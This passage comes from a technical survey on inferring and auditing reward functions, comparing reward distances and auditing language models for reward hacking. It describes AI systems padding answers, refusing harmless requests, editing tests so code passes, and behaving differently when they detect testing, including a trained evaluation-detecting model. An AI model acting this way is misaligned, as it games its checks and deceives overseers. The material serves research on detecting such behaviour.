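The test detects a fault only if the fault leaves no single reward that fits both logs. Suppose the robot misreads the remote control in both rooms of both flats. All the log odds change sign, but they still sum to zero in each flat, and the equations have an exact solution in which the bathroom is worth 1 and the kitchen 0. This is the mirror image from the no-free-lunch proof, and adding a third or fourth flat with the same fault would not reveal it. The test would also fail to detect that an owner never sees the dust under the rug, because that owner acts exactly like someone who does not mind dust.

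Identical behaviour in both environments always passes the check, because the equations then have a solution in which all states have equal value and the reward is λ · log π(a | s). Suppose the owner has not noticed that the second door sticks and keeps making the right choice 71 percent of the time. The learner, whose model includes the sticking door, infers that the owner enjoys pressing "move" in the bathroom and "stay" in the kitchen for their own sake. Habit would produce the same result. A false belief that affects the two flats differently may cause the check to fail, but the equations cannot distinguish it from a faulty sensor.

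The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator's values did not change between the two logs. Suppose the owner's reward for the kitchen doubles to 2 before the move to the flat with the sticking door. The owner then makes the right choice there 84 percent of the time. The log odds still add up to zero, so the learner accepts the logs and finds the one reward that fits both. This reward is the same for staying in either room, 9 higher for pressing "move" in the bathroom, and 9 lower for pressing it in the kitchen. In a third flat, where the door opens only from the kitchen side, a robot with this reward would shut itself in the bathroom and press "move" forever.

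More states and actions do not necessarily help. Suppose two environments differ only in how often chance overrides the chosen action, and the effect of chance does not depend on that action. Then any change in how much the demonstrator likes particular states between the two logs passes every condition. Rolland and colleagues' slippery grid is an environment of this kind, so all 201 of its conditions would miss such a change. To see why, write each environment's dynamics as

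Tᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) · D + αᵢ · U,

where D is the intended effect of the action, U the effect of chance and αᵢ the probability that chance takes over. If f(s) is the change in the reward of each state, the learner can solve (α₁ − α₂) · (I − γU) · z = f for z, which is always possible when α₁ and α₂ differ. Adding (1 − α₂) · z to the values in the first environment and (1 − α₁) · z to those in the second then makes the two logs agree.

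A second environment where the same actions lead to different outcomes, such as a flat with a different floor plan, avoids this blind spot. Returning to the first flat afterwards checks more directly whether the owner's choices there have changed. If they have, although the dynamics have not, the learner should not combine the logs.

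## Comparing an inferred reward with a reference reward

A conflict between two logs of the same demonstrator shows that something is wrong, but often not what. Comparing the inferred reward with a reference reward is a more direct check. The reference might be a reward that a designer wrote down, one that another method inferred from other data, or one that people have verified for part of the environment, such as the laboratory. The comparison is difficult because two rewards can contain quite different numbers and still lead to the same behaviour.

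### Why subtraction misleads

Suppose the owner of the two-room flat states a reward of 1 for each step that starts in the kitchen and 0 for each step that starts in the bathroom. One learner infers an "entry reward", which gives 9 for entering the kitchen and −9 for leaving it. Another infers a "reversed reward", which gives 1 for the bathroom and 0 for the kitchen.

| Step | Stated reward | Entry reward | Reversed reward |
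|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen to bathroom | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Stay in the bathroom | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bathroom to kitchen | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The entry reward is the stated reward with potential shaping (Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the bathroom), so the robot still goes to the kitchen, even though the two rewards differ by 5 on average. The reversed reward differs from the stated one by only 1 on average, but it makes the robot go to the bathroom.

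### Removing shaping before comparing

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that avoids this mistake. It first replaces each reward with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ · R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently of each other. Shaping lowers the reward of every step out of s by Φ(s), so it lowers the average reward of those steps by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the change. The average for s′ cancels what shaping adds on arrival, and the last term removes any constant.

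Under the entry reward, a step from the kitchen to a random room earns −4.5 on average and a step from the bathroom earns 4.5. The reward for staying in the kitchen therefore becomes 0 + 0.9 × (−4.5) + 4.5 − 0 = 0.45. Under the stated reward, it becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, which is also 0.45. Both rewards become 0.45 for any step that ends in the kitchen and −0.45 for any step that ends in the bathroom. The reversed reward has the same numbers with the signs swapped.

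EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward leaves its distance from other rewards unchanged. The entry reward is at distance 0 from the stated one, and the reversed reward is at distance 1. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92.

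The EPIC formula does not use the transition dynamics, so it can detect differences between rewards that matter only in another environment. On a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. The EPIC distance between them was 0.27. If the floor is slippery, one of the rewards makes it worth accepting a small penalty to stay away from a cliff.

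They also proved that optimising one reward instead of the other loses at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward and K is how much more often an optimal policy for either reward makes any given transition than the sample does. With an even sample of the four possible steps in the flat, K is 4 and the limit is 640 times ‖R‖ · D. It is lower than the greatest possible loss only if D is below about 0.02.

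### The choice of transitions

In practice, the distance depends on which transitions the sample contains. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They compared several rewards with the true one, using transitions from a policy that acted at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

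| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial method, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial method, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
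| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC predicted well which of the four learned rewards would train a good policy. The adversarial methods also trained policies alongside their rewards, and these policies earned about −5 in the original maze. Judging the rewards by those policies would not have revealed that the rewards were useless for training a new policy.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the comparison fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot and the expert almost never does, so samples from either give a tiny distance, even though training on this reward ruins the policy. Sampling from a mixture of the two reveals the difference, because the expert's moves take the point around the wall and the random ones lead it away from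 the goal. They recommend using samples that cover all plausible transitions.

### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC samples S and S′ independently, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that no agent could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward was not trained on such transitions, so its values for them are arbitrary, and they enter the averages that are meant to remove shaping.

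Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ · R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s and S″ one that can follow s′. They tested both distances on a task with bouncing balls to avoid and on a simulated robot arm, with transitions from random actions.

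| Task and learned reward | EPIC | DARD | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, fitted to labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Balls, learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Arm, fitted to labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Arm, learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC rated both learned rewards in the ball task as almost unrelated to the true reward, although both trained policies that did better than one trained on the true reward (9.6). The researchers had deliberately given those learned rewards features that go wrong on impossible transitions. In the arm task, EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, but their distances differed by only 0.014, even though one reward produced an excellent policy and the other a poor one. On transitions from an expert, the good reward's DARD distance rose to 0.184, above the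 bad reward's 0.064 on random transitions. A DARD distance therefore means little unless the reader knows which transitions were used to compute it.

DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same, so unlike EPIC, it does not account for other environments. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly on tasks with small time steps and smooth rewards, because neighbouring transitions then have almost equal rewards and noise dominates the comparison. DARD can still include some impossible transitions, since S″ follows s′ and may be unreachable from S′.

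### When the sample is small

A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400, and even some of those may be missing from the data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that the usual estimate of EPIC divides by the expected number of transitions, even when some are missing from the sample. If a state should have eight successors and the sample contains two, the estimate subtracts only about a quarter of the shaping.

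They demonstrated this with eight states and a reward of 1 for every transition, to which they added random shaping. EPIC should always give the same standardized reward for a given transition. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of that reward was 0 when the sample included every transition, 2.84 when a third were missing, and 7.36 when 77 percent were missing.

Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), builds its averages from successors that appear in the data:

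C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ and S₂ are successors of s′ and s, S₃ and S₄ are the start and end states of all sampled transitions, and S₅ and S₆ are successors of S₁ and S₂. The first three averages cancel shaping as EPIC's do, but leave some shaping terms for S₁ through S₄, which the last four averages cancel. In theory, the remaining error relative to the size of the reward is at most a third of EPIC's upper bound and half of DARD's. However, this measure favors SRRD because it divides the error by an upper bound that grows with the number of terms in the formula.

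The experiments are more convincing. On grids where the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, fewer than 10 percent of conceivable transitions were available. EPIC was little better there at recognising equivalent rewards than a plain correlation with no correction for shaping, while SRRD was much better than both.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to work out which agent had produced a given reward, by finding the most similar rewards of known origin. They tested this in seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with one hand-specified reward and three inverse reinforcement learning methods in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. Averaged over the 21 cases with inferred rewards, accuracy was 68 percent for plain correlation, 71 percent for both EPIC and DARD, and 75 percent for SRRD. The distances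 are useful for telling agents apart, but these tests did not check whether a reward at a small distance is safe to optimise.

### Limits on regret in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's limit on regret depends on the size of the reward instead of how much a policy can lose. For example, the limit for the entry reward is nine times the limit for the stated reward, although a bad policy loses the same amount under both.

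Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances remove shaping and also differences in how a reward is spread over possible next states, which leave each action's average reward unchanged. One way to do this is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ · V(S′)],

where S′ is the next state and V gives the values under any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. In the flat, this again yields 0.45 and −0.45. The method then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Skalse and Abate used a distance of this kind to define robustness to misspecification.

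Suppose the inferred reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. If J is the total true reward of a policy and d the STARC distance, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d,

where U is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower limit: for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the same quantity. Any other distance with both guarantees can differ from a STARC distance only by bounded factors.

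On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. The distances are harder to estimate in large environments. In the robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 between opposite ones. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but an auditor could not have used the regret limit. Nyanhongo and colleagues note that computing V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid.

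Some recent work compares rankings of whole trajectories instead. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a trajectory alignment coefficient, which is 1 if two rewards rank a set of trajectories identically and −1 if their rankings are reversed. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers this coefficient to training a policy because it takes fewer resources. But reward shaping can change such a ranking when trajectories start in different states. Gleave and colleagues showed that a similar measure, the correlation between total returns, can then range from agreement to opposition.

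### How an average hides the worst state

Suppose a building has 10,000 rooms and the robot can go directly from any room to any other. Half the rooms are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The inferred reward is right about every room except one that is worth 0, which it values at 2. A robot that optimises this reward goes to that room, stays there and gains none of the reward it could have had. The EPIC distance over evenly sampled moves is still only 0.02, lower than that of any learned reward in the maze. A STARC distance is also 0.02, and the STARC guarantee holds only because U is at least 50 in this building.

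Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a limit that takes account of where the optimiser goes. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards on the states and actions of some base policy. For a new policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in inferred reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the states and actions of the base policy. If it spends all its time in one state that the base policy occupies a fraction f of the time, χ² is 1/f − 1.

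If the base policy visits the 10,000 rooms evenly, r is 0.9992. By the inferred reward, moving to the overrated room gains 3 standard deviations, but χ² is 9,999 and the penalty is 4. The formula therefore allows for a loss of 1, and the robot does lose exactly 1. A robot with the same inferred reward could instead divide its time among all the rooms that look worth at least 1, much as in quantilisation. Its χ² would be about 1, and it would be guaranteed a gain of 0.96 out of a possible 1.

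Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes and a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. The base policy earned a true reward of 5.86. Training on the observed reward alone reduced this to 2.35, while adding a penalty based on χ² raised it to 9.17. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, the observed and true rewards were also correlated under ordinary behaviour but diverged once training began. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the idea by training against the whole set of rewards that remain sufficiently correlated with the true one.

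### What an auditor should report

An auditor who reports a distance should also report how many transitions were used to compute it, which policies produced them, and which reachable states they missed. A state that never appears in the sample has no effect on the distance. In the building, a random sample of 1,024 moves has only about a 10 percent chance of including a move into the overrated room. The sample should therefore include transitions from a policy trained on the inferred reward, because that policy is the most likely to find such a room. This does require training a policy, but an auditor can do it in simulation.

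The auditor should also say which states account for the disagreement. If x and y are the two rewards after removing shaping and rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

D² = ¼ · E[(x − y)²],

so each transition makes its own contribution. In the building, moves into the overrated room make up more than 99.9 percent of D². Once the sample contains one, a list sorted by the size of the disagreement will put it at the top, however small the average. States where the inferred reward exceeds the reference deserve the most attention, because they are the ones that attract an optimiser.

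Comparing the inferred reward with a reference can't reveal an error they share. The vacuum robot that dumps dirt in order to clean it up has a reward very close to the one its designer wrote, so comparing the two would show nothing wrong. If the inferred reward is at distance D from the reference, and the reference is within ε of the true reward, then the inferred reward is at most D + ε from the true one, but someone has to establish ε independently. Without a trusted reference, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and having more confidence in the larger groups. That is reasonable when the methods fail in different ways, but if they all learned from the same jammed sensor, they may agree only because they share its error.

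*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which evaluates systems in which language models write and revise reward functions for simulated robots, gives a recent example of a flawed reference. On one set of manipulation tasks, the resulting rewards had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference rewards supplied with the tasks, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But the distance hardly predicted how well the trained policies performed, with rank correlations of −0.08 on these tasks and 0.08 on a second set. One likely reason is that the comparison used only transitions from competent policies, the kind of sample that missed the Mirage. Another is that some rewards are easier to learn from than others, a difference EPIC is designed not to measure.

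Policies could also exploit the reference rewards. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the available reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. An inferred reward that matched the reference perfectly would reward the same behaviour.

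## Auditing trained language models for reward hacking

An auditor checking a language model for reward hacking rarely has a reference reward to trust, because the training reward is the one under suspicion. But the auditor may have a copy of the model from before that training to compare it with. Developers usually start with a model that already follows instructions and train it further to score well with a reward model. This should make behaviours that score highly more common, including unwanted ones. For example, a model may pad its answers because longer ones score higher, agree with whatever the user believes, or edit the tests meant to check its code.

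### Inferring a reward from what training changed

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, infer a reward from the difference between the two models. They assume that training maximises a reward R minus a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the original model π₀. If training fully succeeds, the trained model π₁ gives response y to prompt x with probability

π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

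where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives

R(x, y)/λ = log [π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + log Z(x).

The reward of a response depends on how much more likely training made it. Suppose a model gives a long answer to a question 40 percent of the time before training and 80 percent afterwards, and otherwise gives a short one, whose probability falls from 60 to 20 percent. The logarithm of the probability after training divided by the probability before is 0.69 for the long answer and −1.10 for the short one, so the long answer's reward is 1.79 higher. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the method cannot be used to compare the rewards of answers to different prompts.

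An auditor who can read off both models' probabilities could calculate this ratio directly. Beigi and colleagues assume that the auditor can only collect responses, so they train a separate network to estimate the reward. For each prompt, the network sees five responses, one from the trained model and four from the original, and has to pick out the one from the trained model. It assigns response i the probability

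exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(x, yⱼ)),

and the unknown Z(x) cancels. In the example, if one of the five answers is long and the other four are short, the long one comes from the trained model with probability 2 / (2 + 4 × ⅓), or 60 percent.

This equation has a solution for any two models, so a good fit does not show that training optimized a reward. If a software bug had made the model ramble, the method would infer a reward for rambling. The method also detects only changes between the two models. If a model flattered its users 30 percent of the time before training and still does afterwards, the method infers no reward for flattery.

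To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models in turn and compared the inferred rewards with the real ones. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and averaged 0.865. The paper's headline figure of 0.89 is the best of the five. The inferred and real rewards also agreed on about 91 percent of the responses in the top tenth, where hacking is most likely. The researchers then trained the original model on each inferred reward. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the model trained on the real reward in 48 percent of comparisons, close to an even split. A model trained to imitate those answers directly reached only 38.5 percent.

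A faithful copy of a reward model also copies its faults, and the next task is to find them.

### Finding the features behind known hacks

The inferred reward is a neural network that outputs a single number. To see what it rewards, Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as restating the question. The last layer of the reward network is linear, so the reward splits into a sum:

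R(x, y) ≈ Σ ωᵢ · fᵢ(x, y) + constant,

where fᵢ is the activity of feature i and ωᵢ is the reward for each unit of it.

The auditor then needs a set of responses that are known to be hacks, such as padded answers with high scores. For each feature, the method calculates the average contribution to reward on these hacks, H̄ᵢ, and compares it with the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the contribution over a broad sample of responses:

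Hᵢ = (H̄ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

It flags the feature if H̄ᵢ is positive and Hᵢ is above 2. The total contribution of the flagged features is the hacking score for new responses.

Suppose a feature adds one point of reward whenever it is active, and it is active in 1 percent of all responses but 30 percent of the hacks. Then Hᵢ is 2.9 and the method flags it. If the feature were instead active in half of all responses, its mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and Hᵢ could not exceed 1 even if every hack contained it. The method can never flag such a feature if it is active in more than a fifth of the sample. A form of cheating that training has made routine could therefore go unflagged unless the sample includes many responses without it.

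Beigi and colleagues tested detection on three kinds of hacking. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hack above a random clean response. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Kind of hacking | Threshold on the reward score | Simple rule for that kind | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimising a stand-in for a known reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
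| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The 22 features flagged for padding fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like filler. These are plausible kinds of padding, and a rule based on length alone could not have separated them. But the comparison favours the new method because it learned from labelled hacks. A classifier trained on the same labels would have been a stronger baseline.

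The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled hacks, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated hacks. It is better suited to measuring a known type of hack and showing what it consists of than to discovering new types.

They also repaired the model by training it further on a reward that penalises the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 percent. In the experiment with a stand-in reward, the known true reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. The true reward played no part in the repair, so this rise is good evidence that the repair worked. After such a repair, however, the auditor should no longer rely on the same features as a detector. When Uesato and colleagues penalised detected tampering, their agent learned to tamper in ways that went undetected.

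### Keeping a distribution over rewards

An auditor cannot tell from a single inferred reward how many others would fit. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) therefore compute a posterior over rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir did for small simulated problems. In their main test, they trained language models to continue text without toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They then paired continuations of the same prompt, o⁺ from the trained model and o⁻ from the original.

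Their reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(o), where φ(o) lists numbers taken from the language model's own internal representation of the text. The prior on each weight is a normal distribution around zero. The likelihood that o⁺ is the better of the two is

P(o⁺ beats o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · θ·Δφ)), with Δφ = φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻),

where α is a fixed scale. This is the formula from *IR3* with one original response instead of four, so the two methods estimate the same ratio. They differ in that Bou and colleagues restrict the reward to a weighted sum and keep track of uncertainty about the weights.

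They split the data into five rounds and use each round's posterior as the prior for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the log determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logs of the weights' variances. A lower number means a narrower posterior. The table compares one round with five for a model with a billion parameters.

| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
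|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Correct choices between paired continuations | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| AUROC for recognising toxic text | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Bou and colleagues interpret the drop in the log-determinant as direct evidence that ambiguity has decreased. They also propose that if the posterior ever widened, the auditor could take this as a warning of conflicting evidence or a misspecified reward.

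### Why the posterior always narrows

The warning would never come, because under this model the posterior cannot widen. Bou and colleagues approximate it with an independent normal distribution for each weight. At the best approximation, the variance of a weight after a round satisfies

1/σ²(new) = 1/σ²(old) + α² · Σ Δφᵢ² · E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the pairs in that round, Δφᵢ is the difference in the relevant feature, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that the trained model's response wins. Both factors in the sum are zero or positive whatever the data are, so the variance can only shrink or stay the same. If it ever grew, the optimisation would have failed.

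Random labels can make the posterior narrower than consistent ones. Take a single feature with α = 1, a prior variance of 1, and 100 pairs that each differ by 1 in that feature. If the trained model's response always has more of the feature, the best-fitting weight is about 3.4 and p is about 0.97, so p(1 − p) is only 0.03 and the variance falls to roughly 0.24. If a coin flip decides which response counts as the trained model's, the weight stays near 0 and p near 0.5, so p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the variance falls to roughly 0.04. The variance is about six times smaller with random labels, but we learn only that the feature doesn't matter.

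Contraction therefore shows only that the learner has seen more pairs that differ in the measured features, not that the reward is right, or even that one exists. Rewards that are not weighted sums of these features have zero prior probability, so they are not part of the ambiguity that the posterior measures. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five rounds, so the gap between −196 and −897 must come from a difference in the amount of data or from the approximation. If the features are the 2,048 numbers in the model's hidden state, the gap amounts to an average reduction of only 29 percent in each variance.

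Accuracy on new pairs is more informative because it can fall. It barely changed here, though perfect accuracy is unlikely because the trained model does not always write the less toxic continuation. The calibration results are harder to interpret. Bou and colleagues report a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.053 for these predictions. Each wrong choice between two responses contributes at least 0.25 to the average, so 75.2 percent accuracy implies a score of at least 0.062. The two figures must come from different sets of predictions, perhaps before and after a rescaling step.

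### Planted cues and retraining

Bou and colleagues also tested whether an auditor can use the posterior to find inputs on which the inferred reward is unreliable. They added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to distinguish the affected responses from clean ones. The variance of the inferred reward did this with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average inferred reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity score.

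This is useful, but mainly as a test for unusual text. In a model of this kind, the variance of the reward is Σ φⱼ² σⱼ², which grows as the features move away from their usual values. The variance had a correlation of 0.989 with a standard measure of distance from the training data, so an ordinary outlier detector would probably have done about as well. Neither would flag cues that were common in the training data, which are the ones a model is most likely to have learned to exploit.

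The last part of the audit is the most convincing because an incorrect reward can fail it. Bou and colleagues retrained the original model using the average inferred reward from each round. The model trained on the first round's reward produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. With the rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. Retraining therefore exposed a problem with the first reward, which had fitted its data and would have looked acceptable to an auditor who checked only for contraction.

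These results come from models with at most eight billion parameters and continuations of about 20 tokens. The method also found a usable reward, with 73 percent accuracy on pairs, when the known reward measured helpfulness instead of toxicity.

### Whole responses and single steps

Both methods treat a complete response as one action. The episode ends after the model responds to the prompt, so no action affects which state comes next. Potential shaping then amounts to adding a constant for each prompt, and Beigi and colleagues prove that their method leaves exactly this ambiguity. The constant does not affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. But the auditor cannot use tests that rely on transitions, such as inferring the value of one state from another or changing the transition dynamics to see whether one reward still explains the behaviour. The auditor can still compare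 rewards across paraphrases or against a reference reward.

Dividing a response into smaller steps does not make these tests usable. *rePIRL* (2026) infers a reward for every token a reasoning model writes. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token to it. These transitions are the same in every environment, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

Agents that use tools are more promising, because an auditor can alter the consequences of their actions. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 2 if its program passes the tests. It can repair the program, which works half the time and so has an expected reward of 1, or edit the tests, which always works and has an expected reward of 2. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 edits the tests 73 percent of the time. An agent that is indifferent to passing but gets a reward of 1 for editing the tests would do the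 same. The auditor can distinguish the two by changing the environment so that editing the tests makes the program pass only half the time. The first agent then edits the tests 50 percent of the time, while the second continues to do so 73 percent of the time.

Researchers have begun to infer rewards for agents of this kind, though not yet to audit them. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) models an agent's work as a Markov decision process and infers a reward for each step from ranked trajectories in order to improve the agent. The rankings can come from another language model that judges the results, so the inferred reward reflects the judge's preferences, which may differ from what the agent pursues. The text gridworlds of Çağatan and Zhao would suit a first trial of an audit because the transitions and hidden rewards in these environments are known.

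### Models that behave differently under test

Comparing the two coding agents works only if they treat the altered environment like any other. Every inference from a model's log relies on the assumption that the model behaves similarly elsewhere. A model whose behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested violates this assumption.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem as a theorem with three assumptions:

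- The auditor observes the model only in a finite set of situations.
- The model's behaviour can depend on information that is correlated with being tested.
- There are two possible models that behave identically in all the observed situations and differently in others.

No test based on the observed behaviour can then tell the two models apart. The probability of any record is the product of the probabilities of the auditor's choices and the model's responses, and these probabilities are the same for both models. More data from the same tests would not help, just as further readings could not distinguish the two flats in which every room read 1.

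The proof is short because the third assumption already gives most of the result. The theorem does not show that any real model behaves this way. Santos-Grueiro describes it as a conditional limit and notes that tests can still reveal violations and measure how a model behaves under a given protocol. For inverse reinforcement learning, the theorem implies that a reward inferred from a test log describes the model's behaviour under test, and that extending that reward to other settings requires a further assumption.

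In a simulated example, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. Guardrails are always visible in the tests but only half the time elsewhere. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are scarce. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. Outside the tests, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.4 percent. An auditor who fitted rewards to the test logs would have inferred the same reward for both.

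Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to output one label when its instructions said it was being evaluated and a different label when they said it was deployed. The model did this perfectly with the wording used in training. With paraphrased instructions, it gave the intended label only 15.9 percent of the time and gave neither label in two thirds of cases. An auditor who varied the wording would have noticed something odd, but would hardly ever have seen the deployment behaviour, because the deployment label appeared only once in 2,880 attempts. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but does not show that ordinary training produces one.

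A more constructive result limits how much a model's behaviour can change. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is being tested, with both cases equally likely. The probability of any action can then differ between the two settings by at most

√(2 · I).

If I is 0.02 nats, the limit is 20 percentage points, and halving that limit requires a test that reveals only a quarter as much information. On the bridge, where the guardrails are missing from half of the other layouts, I is 0.22 nats and the limit is 66 points, while the actual gap was 48 points. Making tests more like ordinary use therefore restricts this kind of behaviour, but even a limit of 1 percentage point is too high for an action that must never happen.

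### How many tests an auditor would need

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far off an auditor's estimate of risk can be when the conditions for unsafe behaviour are rare in tests but common in use. Suppose these conditions occur in a fraction ε of test inputs and a fraction δ of real ones, and that they raise the average loss by L. For any way of estimating the risk from m random test inputs, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

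(δ · L / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If the conditions occur in one of every 10,000 test inputs and half of all real inputs, and L is 1, then the error after 1,000 tests is at least 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of encountering the conditions at least once.

Srivastava also shows that an auditor with access to the model's internals can do better by using a probe that detects when the model is in its unsafe mode. If the probe is right 90 percent of the time in either mode, about 15,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. But this auditor is also allowed to sample inputs from real use, while the auditor who only reads responses is not. The unsafe conditions would appear in half of the real inputs, so an auditor who only read responses would be almost certain to encounter them within ten inputs.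 Much of the advantage in this example therefore comes from the real inputs rather than the probe. The probe matters more when the auditor cannot obtain real inputs, but then someone has to establish its accuracy without seeing the unsafe behaviour.

### What behaviour can still rule out

With stronger assumptions about the agent, an auditor can make some predictions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the auditor observes it, and that it chooses the action that is best according to its own world model. They ask which actions the auditor can rule out in a new environment.

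In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. Among the 40 percent of patients with a certain blood pressure, everyone recovers on A and half recover on B. The system will now treat patients who take a drug that gives all of them this blood pressure. Treatment A seems the obvious choice. But the auditor has no evidence of what the system believes would happen to the other 60 percent if their blood pressure changed. The smallest advantage it could attribute to A is

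P(this blood pressure and recovery on A) + P(this blood pressure and no recovery on B) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4,

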